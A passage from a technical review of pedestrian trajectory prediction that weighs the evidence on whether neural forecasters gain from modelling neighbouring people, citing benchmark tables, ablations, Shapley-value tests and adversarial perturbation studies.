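They still argue for pooling, saying it makes forecasts more plausible. They set up four artificial encounters, such as two people meeting head-on and a fast walker coming up behind a slow one, and drew 300 forecasts for each. The predicted paths avoided the other person when the model used pooling, but some led to a collision when it didn't. Plausible forecasts are useful, but this is thin evidence that pooling produces them, because the team tested only four scenes of its own design and gave no count of collisions.

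Later teams have often used the version without pooling to represent Social GAN because it scores better. Beating that version is not evidence for or against interaction modelling.

### Constant velocity against neural networks

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compares neural networks with the constant velocity model and with a variant of that model that produces 20 forecasts. Each forecast keeps the person's last speed but turns their direction by a random angle, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 degrees.

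| Model | Uses neighbours | Forecasts | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | No | 1 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| RED | No | 1 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| SR-LSTM | Yes | 1 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Linear regression | No | 1 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| LSTM | No | 1 | 0.99 | 2.08 |
| Constant velocity with random turns | No | Best of 20 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Social GAN, no pooling | No | Best of 20 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
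| SoPhie | Yes | Best of 20 | 0.54 | 1.15 |

RED is a recurrent network that feeds into a small conventional network, and SoPhie is a GAN with attention to neighbours and to an image of the scene. The constant velocity model had the lowest average error in both groups. Adding random turns to it lowered its ADE by 11 centimetres. The turns used no information about the street or the people on it, so a good best-of-20 score can come from little more than a sensible spread of directions.

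These results are less damaging to interaction models than they first appear. Only SR-LSTM and SoPhie use neighbours, and Schöller and colleagues copied their scores from the original papers, which may have used differently prepared data. The team did run RED itself, but the whole gap between RED and constant velocity comes from Hotel, where constant velocity had an error of 0.27 metres and RED 0.47. On the other four scenes, they were within two centimetres of each other. Social GAN beat constant velocity with random turns on Univ, Zara1 and Zara2, and lost on average because of ETH and Hotel.

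### Scene bias in the training data

Most people in Hotel walk vertically in the coordinates of the recordings, while most people in the other four scenes walk horizontally. Under leave-one-scene-out testing, a network that forecasts Hotel has trained only on those four scenes. Even without a map as input, it learns that pedestrians tend to move horizontally, which is wrong for Hotel.

Schöller and colleagues confirmed this by changing the training of RED and of a plain feed-forward network in two ways. First, they replaced absolute positions with the displacement from one step to the next, so that the network could not link places with directions. Then they rotated each training path by a random angle. The feed-forward network's error on Hotel fell from 1.59 metres to 0.45 with the first change and to 0.30 with both. Its average error over the five scenes fell from 0.74 to 0.42. With both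 changes, RED's error was 0.30 on Hotel and 0.41 on average, close to that of the constant velocity model.

The bias also explains why the linear baseline of Gupta and colleagues had an error of 0.39 metres on Hotel, well below every neural network in their table, even those with 20 attempts. It can also make interaction models look better than they are. If one team rotates its training data and another does not, readers may attribute an improvement to modelling neighbours when it came from the rotation. Schöller and colleagues suspect that scene bias, and not the lack of information about neighbours, explains a weak LSTM baseline in the 2018 paper on Social Attention, an early attention-based forecaster.

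### Networks given the neighbours' future

With the bias reduced, Schöller and colleagues could test which inputs the networks needed. The target's history added almost nothing, since both networks did as well with only the latest displacement (errors of 0.41 and 0.40 metres) as with the full history (0.42 and 0.41).

The team trained three versions of each network, which differed in the information they received about neighbours. The first received none, the second received the past positions of the 12 nearest people, and the third received those people's true positions over the next 4.8 seconds, which no real forecaster could have. Each table cell gives ADE and FDE in metres.

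| Information about neighbours | Feed-forward network | RED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 / 0.87 | 0.41 / 0.86 |
| Past positions | 0.47 / 0.93 | 0.45 / 0.93 |
| True future positions | 0.44 / 0.86 | 0.44 / 0.90 |

Adding neighbouring pedestrians' past trajectories as input made both networks' predictions worse, and even adding the neighbours' true future trajectories did not lower the average error. Schöller and colleagues conclude that pedestrians' reactions to each other are either too complex to predict or too minor to affect the average error much.

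The result with true futures suggests another explanation, that these networks used their inputs poorly. When two friends walk side by side, the true path of one is almost enough to predict the path of the other. A network that had learned to copy a companion's path should have made better predictions wherever people walked together. If the extra numbers were useless, a network could have learned to ignore them and matched the version without neighbours, yet both average errors rose. The futures of 12 people add 288 numbers to the input of a feed-forward network with only 60 and 30 units in its two hidden layers, so it may well have learned accidental patterns. The team checked for this overfitting, but with paths from the training scenes, which would not reveal patterns specific to those scenes. In one example, the network predicted a path straight into people who were standing still, even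 though its input included their exact positions.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding neighbours to a network does not automatically improve its predictions, but weaker evidence that neighbours do not matter.

### One forecast from newer models

Uhlemann and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. Besides Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, they tested Social-Implicit, a small, fast network from 2022 with separate parts for people moving at different speeds, and Y-Net, a network from 2021 that uses a map of walkable areas. They ran Social GAN without pooling. The table gives the ADE in metres. For the last two columns, the team scored a single forecast after blanking out all but the last two observations, or all but the last one.

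| Model | Best of 20 | One forecast | One forecast, two observations | One forecast, one observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | – | 0.520 | – | – |
| Trajectron++ | 0.271 | 0.555 | 0.559 | 0.566 |
| Social-Implicit | 0.332 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 1.110 |
| Social GAN | 0.477 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.757 |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 | 0.891 | 1.175 | 1.941 |
| Y-Net | 0.399 | 1.117 | 1.496 | 3.757 |

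With one forecast per person, no network beat constant velocity on average. Trajectron++ came close, but its ADE was two to four centimetres higher in every scene. Its final error was lower only on ETH, at 2.12 metres against 2.23 for constant velocity.

Uhlemann and colleagues scored a random draw from any model that could not pick out its most likely forecast, which put some networks at a disadvantage. If the draw and the person's true position come from the same bell curve, the average distance between them is $\sqrt{2}$ times the average distance from the curve's centre to the true position. Dividing Social GAN's error of 0.774 metres by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0.55 metres. This is only a rough correction, because the model's spread need not match the real uncertainty, but it would put Social GAN level with Trajectron++ and still behind the constant-velocity model. Y-Net's scores are also unreliable,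 because the team could not reproduce its published results.

Uhlemann and colleagues examined individual forecasts and found that the networks did worse than the constant velocity model mainly when people were standing still. The constant velocity model predicts that they will stay put, while the networks tended to predict movement in various directions, probably because the training data contain few such cases. This weakness has little to do with neighbours, and fixing it might reverse the ranking. The cases that matter most on a road are those in which a person starts or stops walking during the forecast, and in the example shown, every model failed, including constant velocity.

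The tests with fewer observations agree with Schöller and colleagues' finding about history. The results for Trajectron++ and Social GAN barely changed when Uhlemann and colleagues removed seven of the eight observations. Models that use velocity can still extrapolate from one observation because it includes the velocity. AgentFormer and Y-Net did badly with a single observation, which Uhlemann and colleagues attribute to the missing direction of travel. Some of the error may come from the blanks left by the removed observations, since the models were not retrained to handle them.

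### Two scores for the same baseline

The constant-velocity model has an ADE of 0.39 metres in the first study and 0.52 metres in the second, although it needs no training and both studies used ETH/UCY. The ETH scene, where the model's ADE is 0.58 and 0.995 metres, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap. Over the other four scenes, the averages are 0.35 and 0.40 metres.

Reported errors differ partly because studies treat people who leave the camera's view differently. Schöller and colleagues kept paths with as few as two forecast steps, or 0.8 seconds. Errors grow with time, so these short paths lower the average. Uhlemann and colleagues used data files prepared by Gupta and colleagues. The cut-off paths probably cannot explain a gap as large as the one on ETH. A different time step in the two versions of that recording could, because people walk further when the real interval between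 positions is longer, which makes every error larger.

*TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also reports an error of 0.52 metres, with 1.01 on ETH, so the higher figure is reproducible. But it reports 0.47 metres for the version with random turns, far above the 0.28 that Schöller and colleagues obtained. The scoring also differs here, because *TrajEvo* uses a joint score, which picks the best forecast for the whole group, while Schöller and colleagues picked the best forecast for each person separately. One set of random turns is unlikely to suit a whole crowd, and on the busy Univ scene, using the best of 20 attempts lowered the error only from 0.54 to 0.53 metres.

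*Joint Metrics Matter* (2023) reports that the joint errors of leading models on ETH/UCY and the Stanford data are often twice their usual best-of-20 errors. Training one of these models to lower its joint error reduced that error by 7 per cent on ETH/UCY and collisions by 16 per cent.

### How an average can hide a gain

Defenders of interaction modelling have a good reply to all these comparisons. Most people on a pavement are simply walking where they want to go, and a model can only gain from neighbours when neighbours affect the path. If a share $s$ of paths involves an interaction, and modelling it lowers the error on those paths from $e_0$ to $e_1$, the average over all paths falls by

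$$s\,(e_0-e_1)$$

In an invented example, 5 per cent of paths involve an interaction. A model that ignores neighbours has an error of 1.0 metre on these paths and 0.4 metres on the rest, so its average error is 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43 metres. A better model halves the error on the interacting paths to 0.5 metres, which reduces the average to 0.405 metres. This large improvement in the cases that matter lowers the average by only 2.5 centimetres, or about 6 per cent, which is easy to miss when the errors reported for the same baseline differ by 13 centimetres between studies.

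Within one study, though, a gain of that size should be visible. When Schöller and colleagues retrained their networks with different lengths of history, the average error varied by only two or three millimetres. Averaging can shrink a gain but cannot turn it into a loss. Their networks did worse with neighbours, so the extra input must have harmed some forecasts. In the invented example, a three-centimetre increase in error on the other 95 per cent of paths would cancel the benefit.

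The argument also depends on interactions being rare. If half the paths in the example involved interactions, the same improvement would lower the average by 36 per cent, from 0.70 to 0.45 metres. Schöller and colleagues write that most true paths show no obvious reaction to others, but they give no count.

### Scoring interacting cases separately

Kothari and colleagues built a benchmark, TrajNet++, to get round this problem. It sorts paths into four types:

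- static, if the person moves less than a metre in total;
- linear, if a Kalman filter, which smooths the observed positions and extrapolates them, predicts the end point to within half a metre;
- interacting, if the path is neither static nor linear and the person is following someone, meeting someone head-on, walking beside a companion, or has anyone within five metres in a narrow wedge ahead;
- non-interacting, for the rest.

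Of the 3,146 test paths from ETH/UCY, 53 per cent count as interacting. This figure does not measure how common interactions are, because the team selected scenes in which they occur, and having someone five metres ahead does not necessarily affect where a person walks.

TrajNet++ also counts how often the target's forecast collides with the neighbours' forecasts and with their actual paths. The table gives results for interacting paths only, with one forecast per person. ORCA is a robotics rule for choosing velocities that avoid collisions as long as everyone follows it.

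| Method | ADE (m) | Collisions with forecasts | Collisions with actual paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.87 | 16.2% | 22.1% |
| Social forces | 0.89 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| ORCA | 0.68 | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| LSTM without neighbours | 0.60 | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| LSTM with max-pooling | 0.57 | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| LSTM with attention | 0.56 | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| LSTM with relative velocities | 0.56 | 5.4% | 13.0% |
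| LSTM with social pooling | 0.53 | 6.7% | 13.5% |

On these paths, the networks clearly beat extrapolation. The best network's error is 34 centimetres lower than the Kalman filter's. The LSTM in the fourth row, with an error of 0.60 metres, achieves 27 centimetres of that reduction without any information about neighbours, although Kothari and colleagues attribute the filter's high error to its ignoring them. The filter is also at a disadvantage because the benchmark classes a path as interacting only if the filter has already failed on it.

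Adding neighbours produces a 12 per cent gain on paths chosen to show interaction. This is larger than the gain in ordinary averages, as the defenders would expect, but still modest given that the paths were chosen this way.

Interaction modelling sharply reduces collisions between forecasts, but the rate of collisions with people's actual paths falls by less than two percentage points. The forecasts become more consistent with one another, but this helps much less in predicting where there will be free space. Kothari and colleagues explain that a model can predict a sensible way for two people to pass and still choose the wrong side. Plausible forecasts can be far from accurate, as with the social forces model, which produces no collisions between forecasts but has the highest average error in the table.

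Training usually counts errors for everyone in a scene equally, so a network learns largely from people who stand still or walk straight, the same people who dilute the averages. When Kothari and colleagues counted only the error of the interacting target, collisions between forecasts fell from 7.4 to 5.4 per cent and the ADE fell from 0.59 to 0.56 metres.

The networks were also tested on simulated crowds to check whether they could learn interaction at all. Four to six simulated people started on a circle and walked to the opposite side, following the ORCA collision-avoidance rule, so nearly every bend in their paths was a reaction to someone else. The networks also received each person's goal direction. The best network cut the ADE from 0.32 to 0.24 metres and collisions between forecasts from 19 per cent to less than 1. Networks can therefore learn reactions that follow a consistent rule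 when the destination is known. The real training set was larger, so the smaller gain on real paths probably reflects varied behaviour and unknown destinations more than a shortage of examples.

### Repeats with newer models

Errors on ETH/UCY have kept falling. Yue and Wang estimate that deep learning has cut the ADE by about 20 per cent and the FDE by about 30 per cent compared with earlier machine-learning methods. That comparison does not separate the effect of modelling neighbours from the effects of better decoders, more forecasts or more careful training.

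Zhao and colleagues report an error of 0.20 metres with 20 forecasts for MoFlow, a flow-matching model from 2025, less than half the 0.47 metres of a constant-velocity baseline with random turns. The gap may be inflated if MoFlow's score uses the best forecast for each person separately, as is common. When the team tested models trained on ETH/UCY on unfamiliar scenes from the Stanford Drone Dataset, MoFlow had a higher ADE than the baseline (17.1 pixels against 16.3), although its final error was still lower. EigenTrajectory, a neural method from 2023, did better than both, with an ADE of 14.6 pixels, while Trajectron++ did far worse, at 46.8.

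The lowest error in that test, 12.7 pixels, came from short programs that a language model wrote and improved over many rounds. The programs mostly vary a person's recent speed and direction, though the one Zhao and colleagues describe also contains a rule for avoiding others. The social force model had an error of 33.6 pixels, so a rule about neighbours does not help if the rest of the forecast is poor.

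Few newer models have been tested with a single forecast. *Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (2026), which is mainly about robot navigation, reports both most-likely and best-of-20 scores on ETH/UCY and finds its model comparable to Trajectron++. Trajectron++ was slightly less accurate than constant velocity with one forecast, so matching it would not be enough to overturn the result of Uhlemann and colleagues.

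A model that ignores neighbouring pedestrians can still have a low error. Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi (2026), in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba*, report an ADE of 0.29 metres and an FDE of 0.51 metres for a network that uses only the target's own velocities. In their table, it beats Social-STGCNN and seven other models. They describe the result as a single forecast, which would be far better than constant velocity, but one of their figures shows the best of several sampled paths. If 0.29 metres is a best-of-K score, it is unremarkable, since MoFlow's is 0.20 metres.

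Two other studies from 2026 found that including neighbours greatly improves predictions. In *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026), using several people's paths instead of one person's lowered the ADE from 1.35 to 1.02 metres and the FDE from 2.94 to 2.03 metres. The data came from JTA, a dataset recorded in a video game. Its pedestrians follow programmed rules, which may make their reactions easier to learn than those of real people, as with the ORCA crowds.

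*Socialality Anchors* (2026) used real recordings from ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset. Its ablation compared versions of a network with the same capacity, with and without information about who was walking in a group. Group information lowered the ADE by up to 40 per cent according to the paper's summary of the results, but by 50 per cent on the ETH scene according to its detailed account, so the exact gain is unclear. Even a 40 per cent reduction is far larger than any in the comparisons by Gupta, Schöller or Kothari and their colleagues. The gain came from knowing who the target's companions were, and a companion's path can improve a forecast even when nobody has to step aside.

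## Tests of whether trained models use their neighbours

A model may have an interaction encoder even though its forecasts do not depend on the encoder's output. Schöller and colleagues compared separately trained networks when they supplied neighbours' true futures, but such comparisons do not show how any one network uses its inputs. To test that, researchers change part of a trained model's input and measure how the forecast changes. They have removed neighbours, added invented ones and shifted observed positions by a few centimetres.

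### Shapley values

Removing one input at a time can mislead when inputs overlap. If two friends walk side by side in front of a woman, either may be enough for the model to predict that she will slow down. Removing either one alone then changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by removing inputs in every combination.

Take a model with two inputs, the target's past path and one neighbour, and suppose it has these errors:

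| Inputs available | Error (m) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 |
| Neighbour only | 1.6 |
| Past path only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.4 |

The neighbour reduces the error by 0.4 metres if it is added first and by 0.2 metres if it is added after the past path. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.3 metres. The past path reduces the error by 1.4 metres if added first and by 1.2 metres if added second, so its value is 1.3 metres. The two values add up to the whole reduction of 1.6 metres.

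With $n$ inputs, the value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs without $i$, and $v(S)$ is minus the error when the model has only the inputs in $S$. The fraction gives every order of adding the inputs the same weight. The number of combinations doubles with each input and passes a million at 20, so researchers often sample orders at random.

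### Pavements, roads and basketball courts

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) applied this method to trained forecasters. They removed a neighbour by cutting its link to the target, and replaced the target's past path with that of someone standing still. Their social interaction score is the highest Shapley value of any neighbour in each forecast, averaged over the data. This is a lenient test, since one useful neighbour in a crowd is enough to raise the score.

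On ETH/UCY, the Stanford data and nuScenes, the score was close to zero and the target's own past contributed most. The team then added a random person from another moment or another scene, who could not have affected the target. This person contributed almost the same amount as the real neighbours.

The team also removed all the neighbours at once. The table gives the best-of-K ADE, in units that differ between datasets. PECNet is a 2020 network that first forecasts where a person will end up. Trajectron++Edge is the team's variant of Trajectron++, with a separate link to each neighbour instead of one per class.

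| Data | Model | With neighbours | Neighbours removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY | Social-STGCNN | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| ETH/UCY | Trajectron++ | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Stanford | PECNet | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| nuScenes | Trajectron++ | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| nuScenes | Trajectron++Edge | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Basketball | PECNet | 7.95 | 9.78 |
| Basketball | Trajectron++ | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| Basketball | Trajectron++Edge | 4.78 | 7.49 |

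The basketball data come from professional games, where every player reacts to nine others and a ball. On these data, removing the neighbours raised Trajectron++'s error by 36 per cent and the variant's by 57 per cent. Real players also contributed clearly more than a random extra player.

The nuScenes result averages over types of road user, including cars, so a benefit for pedestrians could be lost in the average. The result therefore does not settle whether the model uses cars when it forecasts pedestrians.

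Best-of-K error may also miss a small effect. Removing the neighbours left Social-STGCNN's ADE unchanged but worsened its negative log-likelihood from −1.05 to −0.95. The neighbours apparently slightly improved how the model distributed probability, which best-of-K error does not measure.

### From a near-zero score to a conclusion

It is tempting to conclude from these scores that pedestrians hardly affect each other. That argument needs the following steps:

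1. Removing the neighbours leaves the model's error unchanged.
2. The model therefore gains no accuracy from neighbours on these data.
3. If neighbours influenced the target, a model that made full use of its inputs would gain accuracy from them.
4. This model makes full use of its inputs.
5. Neighbours therefore do not influence the target.

The experiment supports the claim that the model gains nothing on average. The claim about an ideal model is mostly sound, but it may not hold if the woman has already begun to swerve. Her own path then contains her reaction, and the man she is avoiding may add no further information.

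The experiment gives no evidence that the model makes full use of its inputs. Makansi and colleagues reject that assumption, because a model may never have learned to use an influence that exists. A score near zero therefore does not show that pedestrians have no influence on each other. If other evidence shows that neighbours matter, such a score points to a failure of the model. People do step aside for each other, so some failure is likely on ETH/UCY, but nobody knows how much accuracy a perfect model would gain there.

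The abstract goes too far in the other direction when it calls the models "unable to reason about interactions". The basketball results show that the same designs can learn from neighbours when reactions are strong and there is ample training data (7,000 scenes). They did not do so on the pedestrian and driving data, possibly because reactions there are rarer, weaker or harder to learn.

### Removing an input and retraining without it

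Makansi and colleagues removed neighbours from the input of a model already trained with them, whereas Schöller and colleagues trained separate networks. The two methods can produce very different results.

Suppose a trained model has an error of 0.40 metres. Removing neighbours from its input raises the error to 0.55 metres, but a new copy trained without neighbours reaches 0.42. The original model relies on neighbours for 0.15 metres of accuracy, but including them in training reduces the error by only 0.02 metres, because the new copy learns to get most of the same information from other inputs. For example, a row of parked cars and a map can both show where the edge of the road is.

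Removing neighbours can also produce scenes unlike any in the training data, such as a normally busy junction with nobody else at it. Part of the rise in error then comes from the unfamiliar input. Makansi and colleagues checked for this on the basketball data by replacing each removed player with one from another game. The results barely changed, though the check does not cover empty streets.

If removing neighbours from the input has no effect, as on the ETH/UCY datasets, the trained model was not relying on them. A model with a better design might still benefit from neighbour information, but only training one could show this.

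### Deleting road users from Waymo scenes

Testing whether a model uses the right neighbours requires a record of which ones matter. To create one, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, asked five people to watch each 20-second scene in Waymo's validation data and mark every road user who would influence a human driver in the self-driving car's place. Road users counted as relevant if at least one of the five people marked them, yet only 13 per cent did. Cyclists were the most likely to count and pedestrians the least, which the team attributes to cyclists sharing the road while many pedestrians stay on the pavement.

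The team then deleted road users and had models forecast the path of the self-driving car. Pedestrians and cyclists appear only as neighbours in this test, so it does not directly test forecasts of their own paths. The table gives the best-of-6 ADE in metres for three models trained to forecast only that car. The last column gives the average absolute change per scene.

| Model | Everyone present | Relevant deleted | Irrelevant deleted | Change per scene, irrelevant deleted |
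|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.425 | 0.395 | 0.141 |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.265 | 0.067 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.423 | 0.406 | 0.101 |

Deleting road users who should not matter raised the average error by only one or two centimetres, because forecasts got worse in some scenes and better in others. MultiPath++'s forecasts improved in 43 per cent of scenes. The change per scene was far larger, at 26 to 38 per cent of the original error.

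The models showed some sensitivity to relevance. Deleting relevant road users changed the prediction error by an average of 0.145 metres per scene, compared with 0.051 metres for deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. The figure for relevant road users is hard to interpret, though. If the car braked for a pedestrian whom the test deletes, the recorded path still includes the braking, so a model that correctly predicts no braking gets a worse score.

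Roelofs and colleagues suggest that some models use parked cars to work out where the road is, even though the map is among their inputs. After the deletions, some forecasts turned off in the middle of a straight road. Another possible explanation is that scenes with few road users were rare in training. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced the error of one version of MultiPath++ from 0.900 to 0.819 metres and its change per scene from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, which is consistent with both explanations.

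Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that the labellers ignored indirect influence, such as that of the first car in a queue on the last. Neighbours who have no effect individually can also have an effect together. In the simulations, a pedestrian often changed course when the team removed more than two supposedly irrelevant neighbours at once. Some of the reactions that Roelofs and colleagues count as errors may therefore have been reasonable.

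### Simulated pedestrians with known effects

Researchers can rerun a simulated scene without one of the people in it and measure how far the target's path moves. Rahimi and colleagues did this with crowds of about 13 pedestrians who followed the ORCA collision-avoidance rule, then compared the true shift with the shift in six models' forecasts.

The six models' forecast shifts were wrong by two to five centimetres for neighbours with almost no true effect, and by 33 to 72 centimetres for neighbours with a direct effect. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the models already handle irrelevant neighbours fairly well. The small errors are weak evidence for this, because a neighbour counted as irrelevant only if its true effect was below two centimetres. A model that ignored all neighbours would therefore have been wrong by less than two centimetres for the irrelevant ones, a smaller error than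 any of the six models made.

AutoBots, the model that the team examined most closely, systematically underestimated the effect of influential neighbours. The model with the lowest ADE of the six, 0.237 metres, had the largest errors on these neighbours, so a model can predict paths accurately while estimating neighbours' effects poorly. When the team trained AutoBots to rank simulated neighbours by their true effect, its ADE on the real pedestrians of ETH/UCY fell by 4 per cent, from 0.517 to 0.494 metres.

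### Small shifts that make forecasts collide

Many papers cite low collision rates as evidence that a model has learned how people behave around each other. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, tested this with adversarial attacks, which are small input changes chosen to do the most harm. They shifted each of one person's observed positions by at most 0.2 metres, looking for shifts that would bring that person's forecast within 0.2 metres of a neighbour's. All the data were recordings of pedestrian areas, mostly of people on foot.

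| Model | Collisions before | Collisions after | Average shift (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 0.031 |
| Social Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 0.057 |
| Social GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 0.034 |
| Directional pooling | 7.3% | 88.0% | 0.042 |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 0.110 |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 0.071 |

The last two models used differently prepared data, so their rates cannot be compared with those of the others. Directional pooling is Kothari and colleagues' network that uses relative velocities.

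These are worst cases, and ordinary measurement errors do far less damage. Random noise averaging 0.199 metres, almost five times the size of the attack, raised the collision rate of directional pooling only to 17.6 per cent. The attacks also exploit extrapolation. Saadatnejad and colleagues found that the models depend heavily on the last observed position, and moving only that position three centimetres sideways shifts a constant velocity forecast by 39 centimetres after twelve steps.

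Still, a model that had learned to avoid collisions should bend the paths apart again. The social force model mostly did so when given the shifts that had made four of the networks predict collisions. Its predicted paths collided in at most 1.3 per cent of cases, though the team had not designed those shifts to defeat it.

The networks made some use of information about neighbours. In one example, the team designed the attack as if the neighbours' forecast paths were fixed, and it failed because those paths moved out of the way. Saadatnejad and colleagues therefore credit the models with limited social understanding. Further training of the directional pooling model on attacked examples cut its collision rate under a milder attack from 37.3 to 14.7 per cent, but raised its average displacement error (ADE) from 0.57 to 0.60 metres.

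The later paper *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends randomised smoothing to pedestrian forecasts. This method combines a model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input and gives a certified radius, a size of disturbance within which the forecast is provably stable. This guarantee does not show that a model uses its neighbours, because a model that ignored them could have it too.

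In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) attacked newer models that forecast vehicles at German roundabouts. Shifting paths by up to a metre raised ADAPT's error by 34 per cent and Wayformer's from 1.36 to 10.23 metres. But Wayformer's error was almost as high when the limit was 0.25 metres, and when the shifts were designed against other models. Part of the increase may therefore come from something other than the attack itself, such as how the team prepared the altered paths.

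### Do newer models behave differently?

Newer driving models do use their neighbours. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) calculated Shapley values for each neighbour in five models published between 2022 and 2024. They then compared forecasts made with all neighbours, with only those that had helped, and with none. The table gives the best-of-K ADE in metres.

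| Model | Data | All neighbours | Helpful only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop (joint forecasts) | Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Removing all neighbours raised the error by 6 to 8 per cent on nuScenes and by 24 to 28 per cent on Waymo, whereas Trajectron++ had shown no change on nuScenes. Some of the increase may occur because scenes without neighbours are unfamiliar to the models. Separately trained copies of MTR differed about three times as much without neighbours as with them.

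Jost and colleagues found that harmful neighbours offset about 60 per cent of the gain from helpful ones in QEANet, but about 3 per cent in MTR and EDA. These figures only partly support their claim that helpful and harmful neighbours nearly cancel out.

The results in the middle column are also too favourable, because the team used the true path to identify which neighbours had helped, and some will have helped by luck. Five copies of QEANet, trained on the same data from different random starting points, agreed about as often as chance would predict on which neighbours were helpful. Most of what each copy had learned about particular neighbours therefore did not reflect a stable feature of the traffic.

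MTR and EDA distinguished relevant from irrelevant road users better than the models that Roelofs and colleagues tested. Using the same labels, Jost and colleagues found that deleting the relevant road users changed the error per scene by 62 per cent for MTR and 73 per cent for EDA, while deleting the irrelevant ones changed it by 13 and 17 per cent. For MultiPath++ in 2022, the change was 41 per cent for relevant road users and 37 per cent for irrelevant ones.

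Several teams have tried to filter out neighbours who should not matter. Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, use a network that infers who influences whom and blocks attention to the rest. They report forecasts up to 54 per cent more robust to such neighbours, with no significant loss of accuracy. Jost and colleagues added a filter that lowered the error of MTR and EDA by 1 to 2 per cent but did not make MTR better at telling relevant road users from irrelevant ones.

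Jost and colleagues give no separate figures for pedestrians, and recent tests on pedestrian models are less thorough. To test SocialCircle, Wong and colleagues placed an invented person in real ETH/UCY scenes and showed that some forecasts visibly changed course. For its successor, SocialCircle+, they also drew invented obstacles onto the map. These examples show that the models respond to neighbours, but they cannot show whether the response is accurate, because nobody knows what the real pedestrian would have done.

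*Socialality Anchors* goes further by measuring forecast accuracy, which fell when the test removed information about who was walking together, assigned people to groups at random, or put everyone into a single group. The model therefore depends on roughly correct groupings, unlike the 2020 models, for which a random stranger worked as well as a real neighbour.

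## Training experiments in road traffic

Few experiments that train a model on road traffic both with and without information about neighbours report separate results for pedestrians. In those that do, adding neighbours lowers the average error by at most 6 per cent, and adding a street map lowers it by more.

### Neighbours and maps in Waymo's data

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), published when Waymo released its motion dataset, reports results for versions of one LSTM trained with different inputs. Each version uses one second of observed movement to make six forecasts of the next eight seconds. The table gives the best-of-6 ADE in metres.

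| Inputs besides the target's own path | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 1.86 | 2.63 |
| Neighbours | 0.74 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Map | 0.66 | 1.36 | 1.54 |
| Map and neighbours | 0.63 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Map and traffic signals | 0.65 | 1.34 | 1.52 |
| Map, neighbours and traffic signals | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.34 |

Without a map, including neighbours cut the error by 37 per cent for vehicles and 19 per cent for cyclists but did not reduce it for pedestrians. With a map, it cut the error by 12 per cent for vehicles and about 5 per cent for cyclists and pedestrians. Neighbours therefore seem to improve vehicle forecasts partly by indicating the layout of the road, since a line of cars marks out a lane. Roelofs and colleagues suspected that parked cars also indicate the layout.

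Without a map, including neighbours lowered the pedestrian miss rate from 22 to 18 per cent. It therefore prevented some large errors, a benefit the averages do not show. When the model had a map, the miss rate was 14 per cent with or without neighbours. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so differences of a centimetre or two may be due to chance.

### Snapshot and the choice of neighbours

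Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on pedestrians in *Snapshot*, for which they built a pedestrian benchmark from Argoverse 2. The original validation data contain only 1,572 suitable pedestrian tracks, because each needs five seconds of observation. They instead required one second and started a new sample every half second, which produced more than a million samples, with 126,996 tracks in the test set.

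The Snapshot model makes a single forecast of a pedestrian's movement over the next six seconds. It uses attention to combine the pedestrian's past path with those of up to seven neighbours, and then to relate the result to the 100 nearest map lines within 20 metres.

The team tried selecting the seven nearest road users and, alternatively, the seven with the highest collision risk. They calculated this risk from how soon and how closely each road user would approach if everyone kept their present motion, and from how fast that road user's bearing changes. Selecting by collision risk can include a fast car 30 metres away that selecting by distance would leave out if seven people were standing at a nearer bus stop.

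| Version | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.793 | 1.776 |
| Snapshot, nearest neighbours but no map | 0.647 | 1.444 |
| Snapshot, map but no neighbours | 0.583 | 1.286 |
| Snapshot, map and nearest neighbours | 0.565 | 1.246 |
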